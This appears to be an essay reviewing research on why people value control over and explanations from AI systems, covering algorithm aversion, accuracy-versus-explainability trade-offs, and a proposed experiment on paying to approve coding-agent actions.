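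Researchers in France and Japan studied why people value being in charge and found that neither a wish for power over another person nor a wish to be independent of them explained it. In a separate experiment, people gave up money for control whether they stood to win or lose. They seemed to know they were giving it up, which makes a simple mistake about the odds a less likely explanation.

But in all these experiments, the alternative to relying on oneself was another person or an artificial game, not an AI system. People may also bet on their own quiz answers out of pride, which they probably wouldn't feel when approving an agent's request to rename a file.

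### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

Algorithm aversion cost participants money in experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey. After seeing a statistical model err, they passed it over, although its forecasts were better. The same researchers' later experiments suggest that low trust after an error does not fully explain this choice.

In those experiments, participants chose between their own forecasts and a model's, again for money. They were much more likely to choose the model if they could adjust its forecasts, even very slightly. Allowing larger adjustments made little difference. Participants who could adjust the forecasts also earned more, because they relied more on the model, which forecast better than they did.

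People did not find a larger adjustment much more attractive than a tiny one, which suggests that they did not mainly want to correct the model's mistakes. Dietvorst and his co-authors conclude that people wanted some control, but not necessarily more of it. A company that wants people to use an imperfect AI may therefore gain a lot by giving them a small say in the result. It could also exploit this preference by offering adjustments that make users feel better but change almost nothing.

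Wheeler and colleagues cite experiments in which people gave an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's, and others in which people relied on algorithms less for tasks they saw as subjective. The finding about subjective tasks would fit the low score for mental health in their own survey. The survey also found that people who had already used AI for a task wanted more automation, although they had probably seen it make mistakes. But people who expect to dislike AI are less likely to try it, so this result doesn't show that experience overcomes aversion.

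Chatbots differ from the forecasting model because people can rewrite a chatbot's draft as much as they like. An agent that sends an email before anyone has read it takes away that opportunity, even if it writes better. Aversion may therefore be a bigger problem for agents than for chatbots.

Wheeler and colleagues mention an experiment closer to current AI, in which 248 people used an agent built on a language model for everyday jobs such as booking flights and making online payments. The quality of the agent's plan and the user's involvement in carrying it out both affected trust and how well the person and the agent did together. The experiment does not show how much people would give up to be involved.

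### Explanation or accuracy

Most people say they want to be able to understand AI's decisions. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people. In the first three, participants considered about 20 uses of AI, from reviewing parole to organising photos. They rated how important it was for people to be able to understand the AI's decisions, even if the AI was accurate. The average rating was about 3.7 out of five in representative samples from the United States and the United Kingdom.

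Explanations mattered more when the stakes were high or when the AI was allocating something scarce, such as a vaccine. It made no clear difference whether the AI decided or only recommended. This is surprising if people want explanations to help them supervise AI, since they would have more reason to watch a system that acts by itself. However, each participant saw only one version, so nobody compared the two directly.

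The researchers then asked participants to choose a point on a slider that ran from an AI that was completely accurate but impossible to explain to one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average, participants leaned towards accuracy. They did so slightly more when the stakes were high or resources were scarce, even though they had said explanations mattered most in those situations.

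These preferences can be consistent. A patient may care more about having a diagnosis explained than a film recommendation, but care most about the diagnosis being correct.

The lean towards accuracy was also weak. The average answer was only about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the answers varied) from the middle of the scale. One end of the scale was an AI that was never right, which hardly anyone could want, so the answers are weak evidence about realistic choices. People might well prefer an AI that is right 94% of the time and easy to understand to one that is right 95% of the time but harder to understand. Nussberger and colleagues also note that they defined accuracy in terms of "mistakes", which may have made it more attractive.

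People given longer to think didn't always choose accuracy. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* describes two citizens' juries in the UK, each with 18 members who met for five days to compare three AI systems in four situations. In healthcare, the jurors favoured accuracy. In the other situations, they thought explanations mattered as much or more, partly because people can learn from them and improve their prospects. A rejected job applicant, for example, could find out which qualification was missing, which they couldn't learn from a more accurate system that gave no reasons.

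Both studies were about AI systems that make decisions affecting the public. People who use an AI tool themselves need a different kind of legibility, because they need to predict what it will do next. Knowing beforehand that an agent might delete a file is more useful than an explanation of why it did. Pilots similarly rank predictability near the top among the qualities of good automation.

There is also some evidence from what people do. Nussberger and colleagues cite an experiment in which people avoided a joke-recommending AI if they found the AI hard to understand, even though they knew it chose jokes better than humans did. A bad joke does little harm, so people lost little by giving up some accuracy. They might choose differently if the AI were choosing a cancer treatment.

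Explanations can even make decisions worse. According to research cited by Wheeler and colleagues, they can lead people to rely more on an AI's advice without making their joint decisions more accurate, especially when the advice is wrong. A language model can write a convincing explanation for a wrong answer, so users may like the explanation and be less likely to notice the mistake. To find out whether explanations make an AI more legible, researchers would have to test whether people can predict its errors, not just ask whether they feel they understand it.

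### A price for control over an AI agent

Researchers could adapt the quiz experiment for coding agents by paying programmers for each working program and offering them two versions of the same agent, one that asks before risky actions and one that acts without asking. Before choosing, the programmers would estimate how much they would earn with each. Anyone who chose the version that asks, despite expecting to earn less with it, would be giving up expected earnings to keep control.

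The researchers could then give some programmers a clear log of the more autonomous agent's actions and others an undo button, to distinguish a wish to understand the agent from a fear of damage. If some programmers still chose to approve each action when they could see everything the agent did and its mistakes had no consequences, that would be much better evidence that they value control for its own sake.

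The payments would have to vary too. Owens and colleagues always offered a $20 prize, so their results can't show whether people would give up about a dollar for control whatever the stakes, or 8% to 15% of any amount. The difference hardly matters for a small task, but someone deciding whether to let an agent do work worth $10,000 would give up about a dollar in the first case and as much as $1,500 in the second.

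The experiment should also last for days. Anthropic's test showed that people become less attentive to permission requests as a session goes on, so someone who would pay to approve the first action may pay to avoid approving the hundredth.
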